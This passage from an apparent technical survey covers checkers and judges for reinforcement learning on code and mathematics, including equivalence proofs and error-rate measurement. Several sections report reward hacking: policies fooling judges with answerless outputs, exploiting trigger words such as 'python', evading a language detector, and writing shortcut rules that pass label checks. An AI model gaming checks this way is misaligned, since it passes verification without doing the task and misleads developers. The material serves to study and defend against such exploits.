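The judge's false positives are the greater danger, because a policy can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe several studies in which policies trained against judges learned to produce outputs that contained no answer but that the judges still approved.

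Some models are too strict instead. In another study they cite, AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A developer therefore has to measure both error rates for each judge. Using several judges may help less than expected, since models tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

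### Where judges are needed

Rules become less useful as answers become less uniform. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. A developer who relied on rules alone for those science questions would mark around half of the correct answers as wrong, which may be a bigger problem than a learned judge's errors.

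No deterministic check, such as a compiler or a test suite, can establish whether code is easy to read, whether a design suits the rest of the project, or whether a patch does what the user intended. A tool can count lines or measure nesting, but a policy can improve these numbers without making its code clearer.

Raghavendra and colleagues had a judge assess some of these qualities using checklists. An agent explores the project and writes specific criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The criteria cover whether the patch changes only what it needs to, follows the task description, avoids cheating (by weakening tests, for example) and is likely to run as intended. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. A developer can see from the list why a patch lost points, which would not be possible if the judge gave only a single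 number.

Some patches passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. For a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers had GPT-5 review the criteria that these patches had failed. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% as unhelpful, for instance because the checklist required one particular fix when others would work. These percentages are rough because they come from one model reviewing another's work, but they suggest that a judge can find faults that tests miss and that its objections still need checking.

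### Combining a rule with a judge

Developers can use a rule for the clear cases and consult a model only about answers that the rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe three results in mathematics:

- TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecked rejected answers during training. The trained policy scored 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points higher than with the rule alone, and each training step took about 6% longer.
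- Another combination of a rule and a model added 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%.
- xVerify was far more accurate than a widely used rule-based checker at classifying answers, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

This arrangement reduces false negatives but keeps the judge's false positives. With the MATH-500 rates above, the share of correct answers rejected falls from 10.4% to 1.7% if the errors are independent. However, the rule rejects every wrong answer, so they all go to the judge, which accepts 33.6% of them. The combination is therefore more lenient than the rule alone, unless the model that rechecks rejections has a low false-positive rate. TinyV's rate is unreported.

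With code, when to use a judge depends on what is wrong with the tests. If the tests are valid but sparse, nearly all their errors are false positives, so a judge is most useful for checking programs that pass. The developer can choose only programs that satisfy both the tests and the judge, reject only programs that fail a test, and leave out those that pass the tests but fail the judge. The judge's mistakes can then lose some pairs or let a wrong program through, but they can't invert a label. If the tests are too strict, as in many software tasks, a judge can help by reviewing the failures, although its false positives then matter again.

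Shum and colleagues also combined tests with their scoring model by giving a solution that passed the tests 1 plus the model's score, and a finished solution that failed the score alone. The score lies between 0 and 1, so the model could order solutions with the same test result but never rank a failing solution above a passing one. After reinforcement learning with this reward, the policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% after training on test results alone. The same rule could produce preference pairs for tasks on which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, where tests alone give none. The order within those pairs would be only as reliable as the model's scores.

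## Labelling by proof of equivalence in restricted settings

A judge model can only estimate whether two programs are equivalent. For some kinds of program, software can prove equivalence or find an input on which the two programs differ. This is always possible in principle for circuits without memory, because they have finitely many inputs, and often possible for particular pairs of programs in richer languages.

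### Joining two circuits

A combinational circuit has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. To compare two such circuits, a tool feeds the same inputs to both and adds gates that output 1 whenever their outputs differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. The tool then gives the miter to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Any inputs that make the miter output 1 are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent.

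The array-minimum problem becomes a small circuit if we allow only arrays of three one-bit numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The smallest is 1 only when all three are 1, so the reference circuit computes $a \wedge b \wedge c$ (where $\wedge$ means "and"). Translation I always returns the first element, so its circuit outputs $a$. The miter outputs 1 when $a$ is 1 and $b$ or $c$ is 0. A solver might return $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$, for which Translation I gives 1 and the reference gives 0.

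Now take a correct program that scans the array. It starts with $m = a$, replaces $m$ with $b$ if $b$ is smaller, and then does the same with $c$. The solver can prove it equivalent to the reference in three cases:

- If $a=0$, $m$ starts at 0 and nothing can be smaller. Both circuits output 0.
- If $a=1$ and $b=0$, $m$ becomes 0 and stays there. Both output 0.
- If $a=1$ and $b=1$, $m$ is still 1 when the program reaches $c$. Both output $c$.

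These three cases cover all eight inputs. On larger circuits, skipping cases this way can let the solver avoid trying an enormous number of inputs.

The saving is not guaranteed, because deciding whether two combinational circuits are equivalent is co-NP-complete. A method that takes polynomial time on every pair exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question. In practice, solvers are fast on many large circuits but slow on others, such as multipliers.

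Circuits with memory need a further step. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for models that write hardware code, uses the open-source tool Yosys to prove equivalence by induction. Roughly, Yosys assumes that the two circuits have agreed so far and proves that they still agree after the next clock tick. The proof can fail even when the circuits are equivalent, because the solver may include combinations of stored values that never occur in use.

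Counterexamples can be used for debugging as well as labelling. *Veri-Sure* (2026) describes a system that turns each one into a concrete test input and passes it to a model that debugs the circuit.

### Equivalence as a reward for hardware code

Shi and Gao (2025), in *EARL*, used an equivalence check to train a model that writes Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They had GPT-4 write problem descriptions, solutions and tests, kept the examples that passed several checks, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that rises in stages:

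1. A circuit that does not compile earns nothing.
2. A circuit that compiles earns more the better its name and its inputs and outputs match the specification.
3. A circuit that Yosys finds equivalent to the reference implementation earns the maximum, and a near miss earns slightly less.

The check for matching inputs and outputs comes before the equivalence check because a tool cannot join two circuits until the corresponding wires are identified. The paper's introduction describes the last stage as test results, but the reward section names `eqy`, the Yosys equivalence checker.

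Training used only the 20% of tokens in each output that the model was least certain about. On RTLLM, a set of 29 design tasks, the trained model produced at least one working circuit in five attempts on 68.9% of tasks. The best earlier model trained with reinforcement learning reached 54.2%. Training on all tokens gave 62.0%, about two tasks fewer than training on the 20%.

Shi and Gao varied the training algorithm and the choice of tokens, but not the reward. Their results therefore show that a model can learn from a reward that includes equivalence checking, but not whether it learned more than it would have from tests.

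*VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee et al., 2026) compared 18 models on two Verilog benchmarks, one that simulates circuits on test inputs and one that proves equivalence. VeriReason models, trained on test results, compared well with general models of similar size on the simulation benchmark, but were only marginally better than similar code models on the proof benchmark. VeriThoughts models, fine-tuned on formally verified examples, were near the top of the open models on the proof benchmark. This may be weak evidence about the two kinds of check, because the VeriThoughts models and the proof benchmark come from the same project, and the training examples are probably similar to the benchmark tasks.

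### Preference pairs from single output signals

A circuit often has several outputs, and some can be right while others are wrong. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) uses this to get preference pairs from circuits that are only partly correct. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 135,000 Verilog modules from GitHub, had it write five candidates for each description, and compared every output signal with the same signal in the original module. Two candidates form a pair if some signal is correct in one and wrong in the other.

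The comparison simulates both modules on random inputs and counts a signal as correct if it matches every time. This takes about 0.04 seconds per module, but it doesn't prove equivalence and it misses rare faults. Suppose a circuit should output 1 when two 32-bit numbers are equal. A faulty version that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one in 4.3 billion inputs, so a million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of exposing it. A solver would only need to find one pair of equal numbers to expose the fault.

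Once the researchers have a pair, they trace which lines of code affect the signal and compute the DPO loss on those lines alone, in both the chosen and the rejected module. Target-DPO restricts the loss only in the rejected program. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on two versions of RTLLM.

| Chosen modules | Code included in the loss | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
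| No preference training | none | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Fully correct | whole module | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| Partly correct | whole module | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| Both kinds | whole module | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Partly correct | correct signals | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Both kinds | correct signals | 62.6% | 62.0% |

Adding partly correct modules helped only when the loss left out their faulty signals. The researchers attribute this to noise from faulty signals in the chosen module. But partly correct modules contain the most such noise, and when they were used alone, leaving those signals out brought almost no improvement. Part of the improvement may come from focusing the loss on the relevant lines of fully correct modules, but the table has no separate result for this.

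*Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) comes closer to labelling preference pairs by proof. Its models write assertions, short statements about how a circuit should behave over time. A checker assumes that the reference assertion holds and searches for a violation of the model's assertion, then swaps the two and searches again. It can distinguish "a reply follows in the same clock cycle" from "a reply follows in the next cycle", which differ by one character in the code. In one experiment, a model was trained on pairs in which the chosen assertion was equivalent to the reference and the rejected one was not. The searches cover a limited number of clock cycles, so they could miss a difference that appears later.

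### Compiler optimization with Alive2

A compiler optimization should make code faster without changing what it does, so the original code can serve as the reference implementation. Alive2 checks optimizations in LLVM's intermediate representation, a low-level language between source code and machine code. It translates both versions into formulas and uses a solver to check whether the versions can behave differently. The new version only has to match the old one where the old one's behaviour is defined.

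Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2 to train a model with three billion parameters. The first part of their training used the reward

$$r = t\,\big(1 + a(1 + m)\big) + b,$$

where

- $t$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise;
- $a$ is 1 if Alive2 proves the output equivalent to the original;
- $m$ is 1 if the output is identical to what LLVM's own hand-written optimization produces;
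- $b$ is a score between 0 and 1 for textual similarity to that same code.

A correctly formatted output scores at least 2 if Alive2 proves it equivalent and less than 2 if it is not equivalent, regardless of how closely it resembles LLVM's version. Similarity can therefore guide the model without ranking a wrong program above a proved one.

A model can pass an equivalence check by copying its input, because every program is equivalent to itself. Alive2 verified 73.2% of the model's outputs before training, but most of these were copies of the input. The similarity terms discourage copying, and a later stage of training rewarded the model only if its code was equivalent to the original and faster.

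| Result on 4,386 functions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent, and different from the input | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Not equivalent | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The final model's code was an estimated 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's own optimization. The estimate adds up the expected time for each instruction. The model did better than LLVM on 20.1% of functions and worse on 22.6%. The software can return the original code whenever Alive2 does not verify the new version, so the model's remaining errors need not reach users.

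Alive2's error messages also seem to have helped. When Fang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning directly from the reward, only 50.1% of its outputs were verified. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the failures from that run, together with the error messages and the corrected code, and resumed reinforcement learning. The share of verified outputs rose to 89.5%.

The rate of inconclusive results is low partly because Fang and colleagues limited both the training and test sets to functions for which Alive2 could prove LLVM's own optimization correct. They also found a couple of cases in which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because it follows loops for only a limited number of repetitions. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) proposes to avoid such limits by having language models write proofs for Lean to check.

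### Database queries

Models that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, usually learn from a test that runs their query and a reference query on one example database and compares the results. *SpotIt* (2025) instead searches for a database on which the two queries give different results. It uses *VeriEQL* (2024), a checker that considers all databases up to a certain size and can return one on which the queries differ as a counterexample.

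*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) applied VeriEQL to queries that had earned a reward by matching the reference result. Over 300 steps of training the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6, VeriEQL found that an average of 32.8% of these queries were not equivalent to the reference query, and the share did not fall as the model improved. In one example, the reference query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

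They then changed the reward as follows:

- 0 if the results differ on the example database;
- 1 if the results match and VeriEQL finds the queries equivalent or reaches no verdict;
- 0.8 if the results match but VeriEQL refutes equivalence.

Zhu and Choi justify the mild penalty by noting that VeriEQL can time out or lack support for an operator. Those cases already keep the full reward, so they don't explain why a refuted query should earn 0.8. A better reason might be that a counterexample database can violate an unwritten rule that real data always satisfy.

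The new reward, which also penalized the model for ignoring background information supplied with the question, raised accuracy by 2.8 points on one benchmark and 3.8 on another. Zhu and Choi do not report how much of the gain came from VeriEQL.

### Asking a model for a proof

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. A language model could therefore write the proof and a checker could verify it, so nobody has to trust the model's judgment. Two benchmarks from November 2026 measured how well models can write such proofs.

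Wang and colleagues asked five models for verdicts on programs in two invented languages, and also had them prove the equivalence of the 100 program pairs in each language. Each step of a proof relates a fragment of one program to a fragment of the other. For instance, if $y = 2x$ before one program adds 1 to $x$ and the other adds 2 to $y$, then $y = 2x$ still holds afterwards. Software checks every step with a solver and then checks that the steps together prove the two programs equivalent.

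The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs that models wrote without feedback, with rates from 36% for the weakest model to 94% for the strongest. When models could see which steps had failed and revise them, the overall rate rose to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%.

A model can reach the correct verdict but make mistakes in its proof. In one pair, both programs draw a row of pixels, but one resets two variables at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labelled them equivalent, but its proof included the false claim that these variables always match at the start of the main loop. Between two pixels, they can be 0 and 0 in one program and 5 and 0 in the other. Models also accept some false steps when they check their own proofs, so a solver is still needed to check them.

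A model may also leave a step as an assumption for the solver to confirm. On 146 tasks that both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna completed, assumptions covered 7% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's. This does not affect the label, because the checker accepts a proof only if every assumption holds. But Luna's success depended on a solver that could fill large gaps, and such a solver may not be available for a full programming language.

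*OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) sets a harder task. Each of its 200 problems pairs two Lean programs for the same sequence of whole numbers. An automated search produced one, which looks unlike anything a person would write, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other from a description of the sequence. Every pair comes with a proof of equivalence that Lean has checked, so every problem has a solution, though some proofs run to hundreds of lines.

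| Method | Pairs proved equivalent, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 1 |
| One-line scripts of Lean's automatic proof commands | 21 |

Three one-line scripts were enough to prove all 21 pairs in the last row, yet 13 of them were not proved by any model. Lin and Chen conclude that models can write correct code without being able to reason about it. Their conditions were much stricter than those of Wang and colleagues, because the models had to write a complete Lean proof without running Lean or seeing an error message. Lin and Chen also tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results show that this way of getting proofs fails for these models, but the strongest models might do much better with access to Lean.

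### The cost of a trusted reference

Every equivalence check needs a reference implementation, and a proof of equivalence to a wrong reference only shows that the candidate contains the same mistake. SQL experts who reviewed 2,500 examples from BIRD, a widely used training set, corrected the reference query in 52% of them. Zhu and Choi found that training Kimi-K2.6 on the corrected examples raised its accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points on two benchmarks, while training on the original set, which is almost four times as large, lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0 points. They attribute the drop to the model learning to repeat the errors in the reference queries.

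Stricter checking can make a faulty reference more harmful. Suppose a reference is wrong on one input in a million. A correct program will almost certainly pass ten random tests against it, but an equivalence checker will find the rare input and reject the program. If another candidate has the same fault as the reference, the checker will accept that one instead, which inverts the label.

Code translation largely avoids this problem, since the source program defines the intended behaviour. But the checker needs a formal model of both languages, and most of the checkers above compare programs in the same language. *FormalRTL* (2026) instead compares circuits with reference programs in C, and notes that few open-source tools for this are still maintained. Wu and colleagues' translations between C++, Java and Python would need a checker for each pair of languages, or a way to convert programs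 in all three into a common language without changing their meaning.

Circuit size also limits formal methods. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that simulation is still the dominant method for checking hardware. The number of possible states grows so quickly with a circuit's size that formal methods can become impractical.

### When the solver returns no verdict

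A solver that runs out of time has not shown whether two programs are equivalent. A developer therefore has to decide how to handle a third verdict, "unknown".

Suppose 60 of 100 candidate programs are correct, and the solver proves 48 of those correct, refutes 36 of the 40 wrong ones, and reaches no verdict on the remaining 16 programs.

| Treatment of "unknown" | Programs treated as correct | Programs treated as wrong |
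|---|---|---|
| As a rejection | 48, all correct | 52, of which 12 are correct |
| As an acceptance | 64, of which 4 are wrong | 36, all wrong |
| Left out | 48, all correct | 36, all wrong |

Counting unknowns as rejections never produces an inverted label if the reference and solver are sound, because every chosen program is correct. But 23% of the rejected programs are correct too, and these are the ones that are hard for the solver to verify, perhaps because they contain long loops or use a different algorithm from the reference. Training would gradually teach the policy to avoid such programs and stay close to the reference.

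The studies above handle inconclusive results differently. Zhu and Choi give a query the full reward when VeriEQL reaches no verdict, as long as the query returned the right result on the example database. Fang and colleagues' formula scores Alive2's verdict as either 0 or 1, so an inconclusive result appears to earn the same reward as a refuted one. This probably mattered little, because only about 1.5% of their results were inconclusive. Wang and colleagues record a step as "unresolved" when the solver cannot decide it, and as "invalid" only when it fails its check.

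For preference pairs, it is safest to leave out programs whose result is unknown. If that leaves too few pairs, a developer can rank proved programs above unknown ones and unknown ones above refuted ones. A proved program is correct and a refuted one is wrong, so neither kind of pair can rank a wrong program above a correct one, although some pairs will contain two correct programs or two wrong ones. If the checker covers only a limited number of loop repetitions or clock cycles, or only small databases, the developer should treat "proved" as "no difference found within this limit" and store the limit with the label.

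## Measuring a check's errors before and during training

Most developers cannot prove that their model's programs are correct, so they train on verdicts from a check that is sometimes wrong. They can estimate its error rate by comparing its verdicts with those of a more reliable method on a sample of outputs. A low error rate is reassuring only if the policy cannot learn to produce the outputs that the check misjudges, so developers also have to look for errors that training could make more common.

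### Estimating the error rates

A developer who is about to trust a check can proceed as follows:

1. Sample outputs from the policy on its own training prompts and run the check on them. Another model's outputs may contain different mistakes.
2. Draw a random sample of the accepted outputs and another of the rejected ones. Label both by a stronger method, such as many more tests, a proof of equivalence or careful human review.
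3. Scale the counts up to all the outputs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.
4. Sort the errors by visible features of the output, such as its format or the library functions it uses.
5. Alter some outputs deliberately, to find errors that the policy has not yet made.
6. Repeat the measurement during training.

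Suppose a policy writes 1,000 translations and a test suite accepts 600. The developer labels 100 of the accepted translations and finds 20 wrong, then labels 100 of the rejected ones and finds 5 correct. Scaled up, the counts are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Wrong | 120 | 380 | 500 |

The true-positive rate is 480/500, or 96%, and the false-positive rate is 120/500, or 24%. (The 20% of accepted translations that were wrong is a different quantity, and it is easy to confuse the two.) The Youden index is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

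$$J = 0.96 - 0.24 = 0.72.$$

A perfect check has a J of 1. At 0, the check accepts wrong outputs at the same rate as correct ones, and below 0 it accepts wrong ones at a higher rate. The estimate is rough because the samples are small. The true share of wrong translations among the accepted ones could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which puts the false-positive rate between about 17% and 31%.

J can be low even when most verdicts are right. Suppose 80 of 100 translations are correct and 97 compile. If we use the compiler to judge correctness, 83 of its 100 verdicts are right. But it accepts 17 of the 20 wrong translations, so its false-positive rate is 85% and J is only 0.15.

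A check's average accuracy can also hide large differences between types of output. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) compared rules for checking mathematical answers with human labels on 5,556 outputs. Exact text matching correctly judged 94% of answers that ended in stray spaces, but only 60% of answers with a unit attached.

The measurement needs repeating during training because the policy's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

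### What the Youden index predicts

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what J implies for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group-comparison method used in *DeepSeek-R1*. It assumes that the check errs at random, with a fixed probability whatever the output looks like. Correct outputs then have an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, wrong outputs have one equal to the false-positive rate, and the difference is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average advantage of a correct output over a wrong one is $J/\sigma$.

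Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's output is wrong, and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model, $p$ changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer until they vanish. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong outputs take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that the size of a positive J affects the speed of learning but not the end point. With a J of 0.5, for example, learning is about half as fast as with a perfect check.

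They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the tests' verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems. Each figure below is an average of five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
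| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every case, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed the model's ability. The claim about the end point is less secure because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the models with noisy rewards were still behind. The experiment does not show whether they would have caught up.

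False positives harmed training more than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues say this agrees with their theory's long-run learning rates, but those rates favour the check without false negatives, which did worse. Their formula for the speed of learning explains the result better. At the starting accuracy, $\sigma$ is 0.19 for the check that rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.44 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs, so learning should begin about 2.3 times as fast with the first. Most programs are wrong at this stage, so when a check accepts most of the wrong ones, most of the programs it rewards are wrong.

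Other experiments with random errors gave broadly similar results, with exceptions. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and because random errors weaken the reward, it stays closer to where it started.

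### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula treats the error rates as constants, but a policy can change them by changing what it writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on the prompt and the output, for example on a particular word. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. The models began with about 20% of answers correct. Because they could compute every true answer, the researchers could add errors to a perfect check and track both the reward and the real accuracy.

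Random errors mostly slowed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. Systematic false negatives also mostly slowed learning, even when the check rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the check accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect check, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the check accepted "Certainly" instead, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The models had learned a style of answer along with each word. "Certainly" came before ordinary and mostly correct reasoning, whereas "python" came with code that the models could not run, followed by an invented result.

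At the start, ordinary outputs earned a reward about one time in five, while outputs with the trigger word always earned one. Training therefore favoured the word regardless of the rest of the output. Egashira and colleagues measured whether a trigger goes with good or bad answers by its conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect check would give to outputs containing it. Conditional advantage and the trigger's initial frequency together explained most of the outcomes they saw with a range of three-token phrases.

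| | Outputs with the trigger are better than average | Outputs with the trigger are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy stops rising too early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare at the start | The trigger spreads, and accuracy stops rising too early | The trigger usually dies out and does little harm |

Measuring J before training would not reveal this danger. Suppose the check's only error is accepting wrong outputs that contain a trigger word, and 5% of wrong outputs contain it before training. J is then 0.95, close to perfect. As the policy uses the word more, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J approaches zero.

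Training with a check that makes fewer mistakes can still produce a worse model. In another experiment, the check accepted answers within a certain distance of the true one, and accuracy stopped rising early. When the researchers halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side, the check made fewer mistakes, but the models did worse, especially OLMo, probably because training pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

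### Why repetition matters

A deterministic check makes the same error every time it sees the same output. Suppose a check accepts all correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, every wrong program has a 5% chance of being rewarded on each attempt, so a correct program receives twenty times as much reward on average. If the check is deterministic, 5% of wrong programs receive the full reward on every attempt, as correct programs do. The policy can shift towards those wrong programs, and more sampling does not average out the error. In the arithmetic experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the policy's outputs.

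Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of comparing several outputs. Xin measured how the errors of rule-based answer checks cluster in 24,998 groups of eight answers by a small Qwen model. The correlation within groups was 0.53, so eight verdicts give about as much information about the check's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may come from question difficulty, because a hard question can produce errors throughout its group.

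A developer can't avoid systematic errors by replacing a deterministic check with a language model judge, which can also make them. Errors in a deterministic check are easier to repair, because a developer who finds one can reproduce it, correct the check and confirm that the error is gone.

Which of a check's errors to repair first depends on how widely each one applies. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems, using a check that accepted one wrong answer to each. True accuracy reached 97.4% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but averaged 84.0% when all 64 shared the same one, although individual runs in that case varied widely.

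The check accepted the same share of wrong answers in both cases. The difference arose because all the problems shared the same model parameters. If the check rejects a wrong answer on 63 problems, training on them also makes that answer less likely on the 64th, even if the check accepts it there. Training has no such effect when the check accepts the answer on every problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem a separate copy of the model, the difference disappeared.

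They also compared two ways to repair a check that accepted one wrong answer on every problem and another that differed from problem to problem. Removing the shared error gave an accuracy of 98.7%, while removing the same number of scattered errors gave 90.9%. With a larger learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. They suggest this could explain why Zhang found little harm from weak MBPP tests, whose faults differ from task to task. They have not tested the idea on language models, but it gives developers a reason to look first for errors that can be exploited in the same way on many prompts, such as a test harness that accepts a printed answer.

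### Fuzzing a check before training

Fuzzing means running software on many deliberately altered inputs to expose its faults. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to checks in five stages:

1. Collect tasks with known answers.
2. Alter outputs in ways that a policy might discover. For code, these include returning memorized answers to the visible tests, printing the expected answer without returning it, and failing on unusual inputs.
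3. Run every altered output through the check and through a stricter version of it.
4. Record both verdicts.
5. Count the errors, and inspect the outputs that only the stricter version rejects.

Ray planted realistic faults in a code check, and the faulty check accepted 56% of the wrong programs. In a step-by-step repair, requiring programs to return the answer instead of printing it cut the false positives from 55 in 100 to 26, and hidden tests removed the rest. Because Ray chose both the faults and the alterations, these results show that the method can locate a fault and measure a repair, but not how common such faults are.

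In tests of existing software, the library `math-verify` accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer, which Ray's stricter rules require. Another checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the 60 but could process only 76% of the test outputs, compared with 90% for `math-verify`. The library `jsonschema`, which checks the structure of data, accepted none of 80 faulty outputs because it could not process any of them. A false-positive rate of zero therefore means little without the share of outputs that the check could process.

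Ray used a simple search through prepared answers instead of training a language model. In 94 of 100 trials, the search found an answer that fooled the faulty mathematics check within two attempts. This shows that a policy would not need to see a check's code to exploit it, if the policy sometimes produces such an answer.

### Comparing verdicts on identical tasks

Some errors are hard to find by altering outputs because there is no stricter version of the check to compare it with. A developer can sometimes change the task instead, in a way that should not affect a correct answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) calls this isomorphic perturbation testing.

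In their tasks, a model reads descriptions of trains and has to write a rule for which ones go east. Suppose `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. The intended rule is that trains with a red car go east. A model can also write "`train0` goes east", which labels both trains correctly but leaves out the reason. A check that compares only the labels accepts this rule. The researchers then rename the trains `t1` and `t2` and run the same rule again. The intended rule still works, but the rule that names `train0` fails.

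On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took this kind of shortcut 4 times, GPT-5 mini with high reasoning effort 83 times, and GPT-5 nano 368 times. Eight models that the researchers believe had no RLVR training took none. But two OLMo-3 models with RLVR training also took none, and the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that RLVR caused the shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the ordinary check and one with the check that renames the trains. With the ordinary check, the two measures of success rose together until about step 250 and then diverged. By step 500, the ordinary score was about 3.5 points out of 10 higher than the other. With the renaming check, no gap appeared.

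The same idea can be used to test code without knowing the expected outputs. Reordering an array does not change its smallest element, so a correct translation of the array-minimum program must return the same value for 1, 4, 7 and for 4, 1, 7. Translation I returns 1 for the first array and 4 for the second, which exposes the fault. A program that returns the largest element would also pass, so this kind of test supplements ordinary tests rather than replacing them.

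### Auditing during training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, detect exploitation from the training record alone, for example from a sudden jump in reward. Two situations can have the same prompts, policy and check, even though everything the check accepts is correct in one and some of it is wrong in the other. Training uses only the check's verdicts, which are identical in both situations, so the rewards, gradients and outputs follow the same pattern. No monitor can tell the situations apart without some other information about correctness.

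Reading the outputs or running extra tests can reveal a check's errors. One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and earlier ones were wrong. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

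Moya and colleagues then audited accepted answers and added a correction to make the errors they found less likely. They adjusted the correction's direction so that it should not slow the rise in acceptance. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The exploit was the same on every prompt and the audits were always right, so auditing a quarter might not be enough for varied errors in real code.

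In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect check on one training step in ten was enough to keep accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy in most cases kept using the trigger, but it learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### What the survey concludes

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi, finds that across the studies it covers, an error's effect on training depends more on whether a policy can find and repeat it than on how often the check makes it. Random errors mostly delay learning. False positives that a policy can trigger make accuracy stall or collapse. Errors tied to particular prompts, which a policy cannot trigger, do limited or gradual damage.

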